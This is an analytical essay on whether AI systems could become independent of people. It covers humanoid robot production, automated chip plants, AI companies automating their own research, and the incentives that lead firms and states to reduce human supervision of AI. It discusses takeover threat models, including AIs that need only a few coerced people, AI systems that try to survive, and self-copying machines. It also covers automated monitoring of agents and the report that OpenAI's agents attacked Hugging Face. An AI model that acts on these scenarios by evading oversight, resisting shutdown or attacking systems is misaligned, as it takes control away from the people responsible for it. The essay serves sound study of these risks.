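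These numbers are weak evidence. In four of the five experiments, the chatbots rated the technologies as easier when people helped. In the fifth, Gemini reversed the order and rated nearly everything as easiest for AI alone in space, although an earlier experiment with Gemini had agreed with the others. One version of ChatGPT had no training data on events after September 2021. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions much.

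The list is more useful than the ratings, though some items seem unnecessary. For example, an AI population in a world without people wouldn't need to understand human ethics. But the list separates the problems that software can solve from those that need factories. Yamakawa expects research on learning to accelerate as AI improves, because physical processes don't slow it down. Faster computers don't speed up hardware experiments in the same way.

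He also points out that people could use their physical abilities as leverage for as long as AI depended on them, and might delay AI's independence to keep that leverage. He worries that this could cause conflict with AI systems that were trying to survive.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

People designed most mines and factories for human bodies, so humanoid robots could use them without much rebuilding, though a self-sufficient AI population wouldn't need all its robots to be humanoid. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports a lower figure from the International Federation of Robotics, which left out consumer and military robots.

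*Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a total for the first half of 2026 that is roughly half the one in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The larger number comes from the head of a Chinese industry group, which didn't explain how it counted. Both figures suggest rapid growth, since each exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025.

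Humanoid robots are also getting cheaper. The average price of one from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). But few humanoids do useful work. More than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times. Carmakers were testing single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants, according to Susanne Bieller, the robotics federation's secretary general, quoted in the Reuters report in The Straits Times. By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

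If robots suddenly became much more useful, manufacturers would still need time to make them. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If the world's entire current output of them went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

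The number of robots at work also depends on how long they last. If factories made 3 million robots a year and each robot lasted three years, there would never be more than 9 million at work. Denain and Rivière assume people run the factories throughout, and they expect production to speed up later if capable robots can help build more robots.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

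Lee relies heavily on past experience with robots. About six years ago, he visited a university where small robots from the company Starship were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and low profit margins limited their spread. Once there is a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

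Cotra replies that a steady trend in production would be a better guide than delays with earlier robots. Going from 16,000 robots a year to 10 million takes a little over nine doublings, which is less than five years if production doubles every six months and just over nine if it doubles every year. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way. But he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough for the trend to have started, and the number bought for entertainment and research is evidence for his view.

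Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts by the early 2030s at any job that can be done remotely on a computer, and at physical work perhaps a year or two later. She recently came third among forecasters predicting how AI abilities would advance during 2025. That is a good reason to take her forecast seriously, but forecasting AI abilities a year ahead is quite different from forecasting how fast companies will automate mines and power stations.

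### Hands, durability and repair

Lee calls the human hand miraculous. It is hard to imitate because it has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't even have the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Robots therefore lack the data they would need to learn from it. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match human ones for dexterity, but Ludovic Righetti of New York University says they can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

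Cotra suspects that robots' software limits them more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Those cars' cameras are worse than human eyes, but they compensate with radar and lasers. Denain and Rivière support her view, noting that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps with bigger knobs on the machines they use. Poor hands therefore seem more likely to slow robots down than to stop them, though building better hands would also slow production. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and robots of that complexity could need three or more times as many reducers.

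Durability seems to be the harder problem. A human body can work for decades and heals from injuries, whereas a robot may need repairs after a few days. Suppose each robot works for seven days between breakdowns, and each repair, including making the spare parts, takes another robot two days. Repairs then take up two-sevenths of the robots' work. If the robots worked for three days between breakdowns and each repair took four, the number in working order would fall even if they did nothing but repair each other.

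Most of the evidence on reliability comes from companies that make or use the robots. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a humanoid loaded 90,000 metal parts over eleven months. It worked about 1,250 hours, or roughly 26 hours a week, and did a single task in an area BMW had prepared for it.

The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot reports that eight of its robots worked around the clock in a tablet factory from 23 to 28 June, according to Dünya's *İnsansı robotlarda yeni dönem başlıyor! 2027'de fabrikalara toplu giriş yapacaklar*. The American company Figure AI claims that several of its machines sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators, according to Kommersant's *IFR*.

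These trials suggest that humanoids can now do simple work for days at a time, but they don't show how much repair the robots would need over several years. Engineers are trying to make the robots more durable. The company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent every five seconds, day and night, would reach that number in a little over three years.

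### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also thinks that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because the workers learned much of what they know on the job and never wrote it down. For example, one person in Taiwan may know which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

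Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this work, because automating it is profitable, and that AIs might become good enough at learning from textbooks and experiments to work out the rest. Companies already pay for this kind of knowledge in other industries, though that doesn't show whether automating chip plants would be profitable. Hindustan Times describes Asimov, a San Francisco startup that pays people to wear sensors while they do their jobs and sometimes covers an employee's entire salary.

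Her first reply is the stronger one. In Lee's example the knowledge disappears with the workers, but an AI that had run a chip plant for years would already have it. Learning by experiment would be much harder, because a silicon wafer can spend around three months in an advanced plant. If a mistake showed up only when the finished chip failed, 20 attempts in a row would take five years. The AIs could test many wafers at once, but their processors would be wearing out while they learned. Self-sufficiency therefore seems much more likely if AIs have taken over the industry before they have to manage without people.

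### The last 1% of tasks

For most jobs, Lee expects companies to prefer a simple robot with a human helper. A robot arm might do 90% of a task, while a person brings it the box of parts so that it doesn't have to walk. Even if better robots did 99% of the work, a company might keep paying people to do the rest. This arrangement would be very productive but would fail Cotra's test. An industry with 1,000 essential tasks would stop without people if machines could do only 990 of them.

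Robots that rarely fail can still leave regular work for people. AGIBOT (2026) reports that its robots at a car-parts company can complete an assembly step in 12.97 seconds, with a success rate above 99%. At that speed a robot completes about 278 cycles an hour, so a 1% failure rate would leave someone nearly three failures an hour to deal with. According to Centrum.cz, humanoids at BMW and other carmakers slow down or stop when a part changes or lies in an unexpected position.

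Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks together. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, by training on a very broad range of text. Her hope that physical work will follow a similar pattern is reasonable, since otherwise someone would have to design a special machine for each odd job in a mine.

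But language models had a vast supply of text to learn from, and roboticists have no comparable supply of data. AgiBot has built a 3,000-square-metre centre, with a mock convenience store, just to collect it. Lee also recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

AIs without people wouldn't have to do every task the way people do it now. They could redesign a machine so that a robot could repair it, or give up products that only humans needed. This would make the last 1% easier than Lee suggests, as long as the AIs had time to make the changes before something essential broke.

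Cotra and Lee would both track the number of humanoid robots, their abilities and their cost, and Lee would pay particular attention to how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The 2026 shipments count somewhat against him by that standard. Cotra says she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

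### How many people AIs would still need

Cotra thinks weaker milestones may be more useful to governments than full self-sufficiency. One is the number of people a given population of AIs would need to keep running. She guesses that today's AIs would need tens of millions, and Lee seems to agree.

The people an AI population relied on might not need any expertise. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could work at least a decade before robots could do everything affordably, if people were willing to live that way, which he hopes they wouldn't be. Cotra suggests that a thousand people might be enough, but Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions, or at least far more than a few thousand, because the work is spread over so many places. The world has thousands of mines and power stations,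 so even one person at each would add up to more than a thousand.

If today's number is 20 million, it would have to halve about every nine months to reach 2,000 within ten years, but only about every three years to reach 2 million. The slower pace seems far more achievable with ordinary automation. Cotra cares about the lower numbers because of what they would mean for a takeover. AIs that needed millions of people would have to keep a large society working for them, while AIs that needed only a few hundred might manage with volunteers or people they had coerced.

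### Biological and molecular machines

AIs might also become self-sufficient without replacing existing industry. Cotra imagines very intelligent AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in a biology laboratory and eventually producing tiny self-replicating machines. Bacteria already copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, without chip plants. Cotra thinks AIs might one day run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours. If such machines doubled every three hours, one gram would become about a tonne in two and a half days, given enough material and energy.

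Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares it to flight. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, yet nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but not that such machines could run an advanced AI. To replace data centres, the machines would need to do both, or build something that could.

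Trends in robot production provide very little evidence about this route. Cotra finds it hard to justify giving the route a very low probability, because an AI far more intelligent than any human might discover new technology quickly. Lee expects such discoveries to take longer, and argues more generally that practical barriers make progress in the physical world much slower than progress in software.

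## The profit in removing people from the production of AI

A self-sufficient AI population could appear without anyone wanting one, if each step towards it is profitable. An AI company saves time by letting AI write its code. A chip maker that is short of trained staff could open plants sooner if machines did more of the work, and the same may be true of power companies and robot factories. None of these firms is trying to make AI independent of people, but if every firm in the supply chain removed its last worker, the chain would run without people.

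Automating one step also makes it more profitable to automate others. When AI does more of the research, an AI company needs more chips to run the AI and test the AI's ideas, so anything that speeds up chip production becomes more valuable. More chips require more electricity and more buildings, which require more copper and steel. The argument fails if some essential job is never worth automating.

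### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have automated much of their own programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Eight times as much code can yield much less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The four hours of coding shrink to half an hour and the other four hours stay the same, so the day's work now takes four and a half hours. The researcher is about 1.8 times as productive, and even instant coding would only double the output. The parts of a process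 that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Estimates of the real gain differ. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that researchers are more than twice as productive if the extra code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. These claims are compatible if researchers work faster but have to wait for experiments to run.

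Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the share as 26% in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous, which would require Claude to identify a problem, solve it and put the solution into use with no human involvement. The company worked these figures out from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

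OpenAI's figures look similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is more than $150,000 over 250 working days, so the company evidently thinks the agents save a lot of expensive researcher time.

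Choosing what to work on seems to be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models can often correct a researcher's mistake, but they would make many of their own if they chose alone.

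Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the agents. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information as patchy and voluntary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. Still, the companies have admitted that the gains are smaller than their most impressive figures suggest, which makes the general picture more credible. Automation of research is well under way, and companies can profit from it long before it is complete.

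### Whether automating a chip plant would pay

As agents do more of the coding, computing power becomes a more important limit on research. OpenAI names it as a possible constraint, and Anthropic says progress could depend on how fast companies build chip plants and expand the electricity grid. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses how AI could bid up the price of computers, and cites an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on why computing might become at least ten times as expensive.

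Removing people from chip plants isn't necessarily profitable just because chips are expensive. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Clara Collier suggested that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC would gain hugely from plants that ran themselves. Lee asked whether people were the bottleneck. TSMC would save thousands of salaries, but he saw no reason to expect huge profits unless the plants also ran much faster.

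Cotra replied that the main gain would come from more plants rather than faster ones. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can easily make, and she expects demand to outgrow TSMC's expansion within a year or two. Collier added that the United States has struggled to find enough trained workers for the plants it wants to build. Automation could therefore let the industry expand sooner.

Suppose a plant employs 3,000 people at $100,000 a year each and sells $10 billion worth of chips a year. Replacing everyone would save at most $300 million a year, or 3% of sales. But if a shortage of trained staff delayed a second, similar plant by a year, the company would lose $10 billion in sales after already paying most of the plant's cost. Avoiding that delay would be worth far more than saving the wages.

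Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he wasn't sure that automating physical work would help build them. If, as he believes, people work in the plants mainly to fix the machines, the shortage is of specialists who will work night shifts. This is a strong objection, because the scarcest workers are then also the hardest to replace. But their scarcity also gives companies a large incentive to train AI on what they know, and Lee accepted that people would try. A company could also train more technicians, which would relieve the shortage without making AI any less dependent on people.

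The same reasoning applies to electricity, but only if the shortage is of workers. A robot that can build power lines is valuable when electricians are scarce, but it doesn't help much if the delay comes from a planning dispute or a shortage of transformers.

### Robots in robot factories

Robot makers could use their own products, which gives them a reason to automate their factories. 하 (2026), in *대량 생산은 테슬라가 먼저 ‘포문’*, reports that Tesla began making its Optimus robots on a mass-production line in October 2026, in part of its Californian factory that used to make cars. Tesla wants to be able to make a million a year. Musk said that reaching 20,000 a week, which is about the same rate, would take at least a year. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to be able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028 and to use them in its American car plants.

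La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that this year's Optimus robots will stay inside Tesla for testing and data collection. They could eventually help make more robots there, but the announced plans don't include making them without people. The closest thing to self-improvement is a software system, described in TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, that would let Unitree's robots write and test their own code while people still judge the results. This would replace some programmers, but assembly workers would still build the robots.

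If robots did become capable workers, they would be cheap. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. In six weeks, it would do 1,008 hours of work, worth slightly more than its price. The example leaves out repairs and electricity, but many companies would buy such a robot even if it took a year to pay for itself.

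### The industrial explosion

Robots that can build more robots could make industry grow much faster than it ever has. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, call this an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers and makes them more productive.
2. Robots and automated factories build more robots and factories without human labour.
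3. Machines build products with atomic precision, and can copy themselves much faster than ordinary factories.

The first stage can't last long by itself, because there are only so many people to direct. In the second stage, robots do the work, and factories can make more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that growth would then accelerate. Twice as many factories could make twice as many robots, and if the larger population of AIs also made production more efficient, output would more than double. Growth would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

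Binder estimates how fast the second stage could go. He uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. He also uses companion tables that record the machines and buildings each industry owns. He assumes that robots do all the work, and uses a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow. He estimates that physical output would double about once a year.

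The economy grows so much faster in this calculation mainly because it can reinvest more. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If factories could make their own workers, each new factory could help to build the next. Binder finds that even with construction delays, output would still double in well under two years, and every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

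The transition would be slower because today's industry makes few of the machines an automated economy would need. Even if AI could do all human cognitive work tomorrow, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

His tables are good evidence about how much steel or electricity industrial growth requires, and they suggest that materials wouldn't prevent rapid growth. But they can't show whether robots could do the work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would also have the skills to operate machinery. If he is wrong, nobody can build the economy that the doubling time describes.

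Forethought's researchers think much faster growth is possible later, with doubling times as short as a week. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 Forethought essay, estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If robots doubled in a year at first, and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, then after about six years they would be doubling in less than a week. By then there would be roughly 260,000 times as many robots as at the start, so a million would have become 260 billion. If the doubling time halved only after every five doublings, reaching the same speed would take nearly ten years and a billion times as many robots.

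Long before that, growth might run into limits on energy and materials. One reader of the essay objected that a factory powered by solar panels can't copy itself faster than it can collect the energy to build another factory with its own panels. If that takes six months, the factory can't make a copy in a week, however intelligent the AI running it is. Weekly doubling therefore seems to need much better technology or a large store of energy from elsewhere, while yearly doubling doesn't.

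### The value of the last 1%

An industry can grow enormously while people still do a small part of the work. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 hours of labour to build, from mining to final assembly, and robots do 990 of those hours while people do the other 10. If a million people each work 2,000 hours a year, they supply 2 billion hours, enough for 200 million robots a year. The industry can't build more than that, however many robots it has.

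Suppose also that each robot works 6,000 hours a year, as fast as a person. The table compares annual output when people do 1% of the work with annual output when robots do all of it.

| Robots at work | Robots built a year, people doing 1% | Robots built a year, no people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.1 million | 6 million |
| 10 million | 61 million | 60 million |
| 33 million | 200 million | 198 million |
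| 100 million | 200 million | 600 million |

With a million robots, the industry needs only about 30,000 of its million available workers. Automating their jobs would slightly reduce output, because robots would have to do ten extra hours of work on each new robot. Automation would save ten hours of wages per new robot, or $300 at $30 an hour. A company would have little reason to spend billions developing a robot that could do those last few tasks.

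With 100 million robots, two-thirds have no work to do in robot production, because there aren't enough people to do the 1% of the work that robots can't do. Removing the need for people was barely worthwhile before, but it would now triple output, making it the most valuable improvement available.

Binder uses similar reasoning to argue that a few unautomated tasks wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He expects somebody to have automated the remaining tasks by then. His argument is reasonable for work that most people can learn quickly, but a shortage of specialists would appear much sooner. If each robot needed an hour of a technician's time, 1,000 technicians working 2,000 hours a year could not produce more than 2 million robots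 a year.

A shortage of people also has cheaper solutions than full automation. The company could double the limit by hiring another million workers or by halving the human share to 0.5%. It would probably do both before trying to automate the hardest tasks. So growth creates a strong incentive to remove the last workers, but perhaps only once AI-run industry is very large.

In a single factory, the incentive could arrive earlier. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) notes that a factory where machines do 70% of the tasks still needs break rooms, parking, comfortable temperatures and safety rules for the people who do the rest. It can drop these only when nobody works there, which, according to the paper, should become possible once machines can do between 90% and 98% of the tasks, depending on the industry. However, a factory owner can also avoid these costs by moving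 the remaining human work to another building, which leaves the industry as a whole just as dependent on people.

### Reasons automation might stop short

Lee expects people and machines to remain complements, with people hired for the last few per cent of each job. This fits the robot calculation as long as there are enough people to hire. But the calculation also suggests that if this arrangement succeeded, the work left to people would eventually limit growth, creating pressure to replace them.

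The human share could stay large if physical work is much harder to automate than thinking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an economic model in which replacing an hour of physical labour takes far more computing than replacing an hour of cognitive labour. In its numerical example, physical work becomes fully automatable only after about 92 years. This assumes computing power grows by about 22% a year. If it doubled every year, the model would give about 27 years. The example shows how a long delay could happen, but it is weak evidence of how long the delay will be.

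Unreliable robots can also cost more than the workers they would replace. Suppose a robot works at half a person's speed, breaks down every 100 hours and costs $2,000 to repair. Repairs alone cost $20 per hour of operation, or $40 for the work a person does in an hour. A worker on $30 an hour is cheaper, even if the robot is free. If the robot broke down every 1,000 hours instead, repairs would cost only $4 for the same work, and the robot could be cheaper than the worker.

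Today's robots seem to be on the wrong side of this line for most work. Musk has named reliability as a central obstacle for Optimus, and people still work faster than factory humanoids, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). This objection is the strongest one for the next few years. It is weaker over decades, because companies can keep replacing the parts that fail most often, though nobody knows how close robots can get to the durability of a human body.

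Capital and permits would slow the process as well. Denain and Rivière looked at how fast factories expanded production in past emergencies. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 25% to 180%, partly because car factories switched to military production. Synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become an industry even with massive government funding. A new industry for robot parts would probably develop more like synthetic rubber did. A delay of a few years matters for planning but doesn't change the outcome.

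A government could stop it by permanently refusing permits. Binder thinks this is unlikely, because the industry would move somewhere that allowed it. That argument depends on rivalry between states and is less convincing for any one mine or chip plant, which a company can't easily move.

The objection that there may be too little demand seems underrated. Ha quotes Park Sang-soo, a researcher at a Korean economic institute, who says it is uncertain how much demand for humanoids there will be even if manufacturers can make them. If customers wanted only 50 million robots a year, the million workers in the earlier calculation would be more than enough, and the last 1% might never be worth automating. Binder replies that raising everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a lot of potential demand, but most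 of the people concerned couldn't pay for it now, and they might be even less able to pay if robots took their jobs, unless governments shared out the proceeds.

Even a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. In Binder's example, where people do one task in 20, that increase would come before the shortage of workers. Growth beyond that would need buyers with other aims, such as armies, space companies or AI companies that always want more computing power.

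### What a fully automated industry would still lack

Suppose that all these obstacles disappeared and an industry needed no labour at all. It could still be owner-controlled automation. To sustain itself without the owner, it would need at least three further things:

- authority to spend money and order its own repairs and replacements;
- a standing instruction, or some aim of its own, to keep operating and expanding when nobody asked it to;
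- secure access to energy, land and materials that nobody could withdraw.

Companies have a commercial reason to provide the first of these. If an owner had to approve every replacement motor, the company would lose money while machines stood idle, so the owner would probably give the system a budget. A standing instruction to keep operating is also convenient. But the owner could still require monthly approval before the industry expanded or replaced major equipment. This would take almost no labour, and the owner would gain nothing by giving up the power to withhold approval. If everyone died, the approvals would stop and the industry would eventually run down.

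Owners do use such powers. Although automated research was one of its main goals, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. It could do this because people still decided whether training continued.

The profit motive may weaken the supervision that tells an owner when to intervene. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, which gives the company a reason to automate the review too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious, according to Mint. An owner in this position can still switch everything off, but increasingly depends on other AI systems to know whether it should.

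## Rivalry between companies and between states

An owner who depends on AI to supervise other AI could slow down and bring people back in, but may then fall behind a competitor. A company that stops to check its systems loses time to one that doesn't. An army that needs a person to approve every shot may lose to one that fires without approval. Two rivals could therefore both remove people from these decisions even though each would prefer that neither did.

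### A game about supervision

Suppose two AI companies share a market worth 10 units of profit, and each decides whether people will supervise its AI. If they make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one removes supervision, it works faster and takes 8, leaving 2 for its rival. But removing supervision makes accidents more likely, and an accident at either company damages both. Each company that removes supervision therefore costs itself and its rival 2 each.

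If both companies keep supervision, each gets 5. A company that removes it alone gets 8 − 2 = 6, and its rival gets 2 − 2 = 0. If both remove it, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. Whatever the rival does, a company does better by removing supervision: it gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival removes it. So both remove it and get 1 each, when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

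The table shows one company's result in this game and in two variations.

| | Both keep supervision | Only this company removes it | Only the rival removes it | Both remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| With a fine of 2 for removing it | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| With managers who fear accidents more | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With the fine, keeping supervision is the better choice whatever the rival does, so restraint is stable. But the fine works only if inspectors catch more than half of the companies that remove supervision. If they catch one in four, the average fine is 0.5, and removing supervision is again the better choice.

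In the last version there is no fine, but the managers would rather share the market safely than lead it dangerously. Each company now wants to match its rival, so both keeping supervision and both removing it are stable outcomes. Which one results depends on whether the companies trust each other to keep supervision. If p is the chance that the rival keeps it, keeping it is worth 5p on average and removing it is worth 4p + (1 − p), so keeping it is better only if p is above one half. A company that would never have removed supervision on its own may do so because it thinks its rival probably will.

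### How much time supervision costs a company

Suppose a company stops other work one day in five so that its people can review what its AI has done. A rival that skips the review does in a year what would take the first company 15 months, a lead of three months. Real leads are about that size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

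Review can also save time, because a company that misses a serious fault may have to stop everything later, as OpenAI did in 2026. So the rival's advantage is probably smaller than three months, and a company with poor supervision could fall behind.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can reward caution as well as punish it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. A company that dropped supervision would then find it somewhat harder to hire. He concedes that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to build more capable AI induces others to race too. Amodei's evidence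 is his own experience of recruitment, which makes it hard to tell which effect is larger.

Competition gives a company a reason to cut human review of its AI, which takes time every day, but hardly any reason to give up the ability to shut it down. Commercial rivalry is therefore likely to make companies watch their AI less closely, but unlikely to make them deliberately build AI that they cannot stop.

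### Why a state might go further

An enemy can jam a drone's radio link or kill its operator. A drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting, but its own side can't call it back while it is out of contact. An army that wants a drone to fight without contact has to accept this loss of control. Engineers can limit the problem by making the drone return or disarm itself after a fixed time, and a drone with an hour's fuel can be out of control for only an hour. Machines that could refuel and repair themselves would be much harder to limit in this way.

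Factories raise a similar problem. A government that fears a blockade wants factories that run on domestic materials, and if it expects to lose workers to bombing or to the army, it also wants factories that need few workers. A country whose factories met both goals would have built much of what a self-sufficient AI population needs, even if it only wanted to survive a war.

Governments have also wanted machines that would act after their leaders were dead. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack had killed its leadership. By most accounts it still left the final decision to officers in a bunker, which suggests that even a government preparing for its own destruction may not want to remove people from the decision entirely.

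Machines that build more machines could make an early start decisive. Suppose two countries have automated industries that double every year, and one begins two years before the other. Its industry will be four times as large as the other's for as long as both keep doubling. If they double every three months instead, it will be 256 times as large.

The online essay *Will we survive if AI solves engineering before deception* argues that the first country with self-replicating machines would have the military power to take over the world. Its author hopes that country would instead negotiate a treaty that banned other countries from developing AI and promised them a share of the benefits. The essay suggests that others might trust the promise because a malicious country could simply conquer them instead of negotiating. This reasoning seems weak, because a country that keeps its promise today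 could break it once it is stronger. A rival that expected this might attack while the lead was still small. Nuclear weapons could deter even a country with a far larger industry.

A state gains power from such an industry only if it controls the industry, so the prospect of a lead over rivals is a reason to build quickly, not to give up control. But building too quickly can cause a loss of control. If industries double in size every three months, a country that pauses growth for three months to test its off switch will have an industry half as large as it would have had without the pause.

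### What military programmes pay for

Current programmes are far more modest. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports that the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones and other unmanned systems for the 2027 fiscal year. The money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. It would pay for buying, operating and maintaining the systems, and for training. After the first years, spending would fall to a level that kept production lines open without making too many drones.

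In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was asking Congress for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Two weeks earlier he had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

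The Pentagon's earlier drone programme, Replicator, was meant to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. Despite the name, the drones didn't copy themselves. Unreliable hardware and supply-chain bottlenecks delayed the programme, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* describes plans for one operator to direct several drones at once. It adds that large groups of drones still can't easily coordinate without people, particularly where an enemy disrupts communications. An army would most want drones to coordinate on their own in those conditions.

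So the money would buy many more drones and reduce the number of people needed for each one. It is reasonable to infer that armies will go on to want drones that repair each other, or drone factories without workers, because both would be useful in a long war. But the budget request is not evidence that anyone is building them.

A government can also punish a company for restraint. The Cipher Brief reports that a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude led the Pentagon to label certain American AI firms as supply-chain risks. In the supervision game, this would be a fine on the company that holds back. But some senior members of Congress have warned against reorganising the armed forces around autonomous weapons without a clear strategy for overseeing them.

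### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 partly test the race argument, but they concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and so bear on self-replicating systems only indirectly. The closest connection is in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, where Amodei (2026) warned that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

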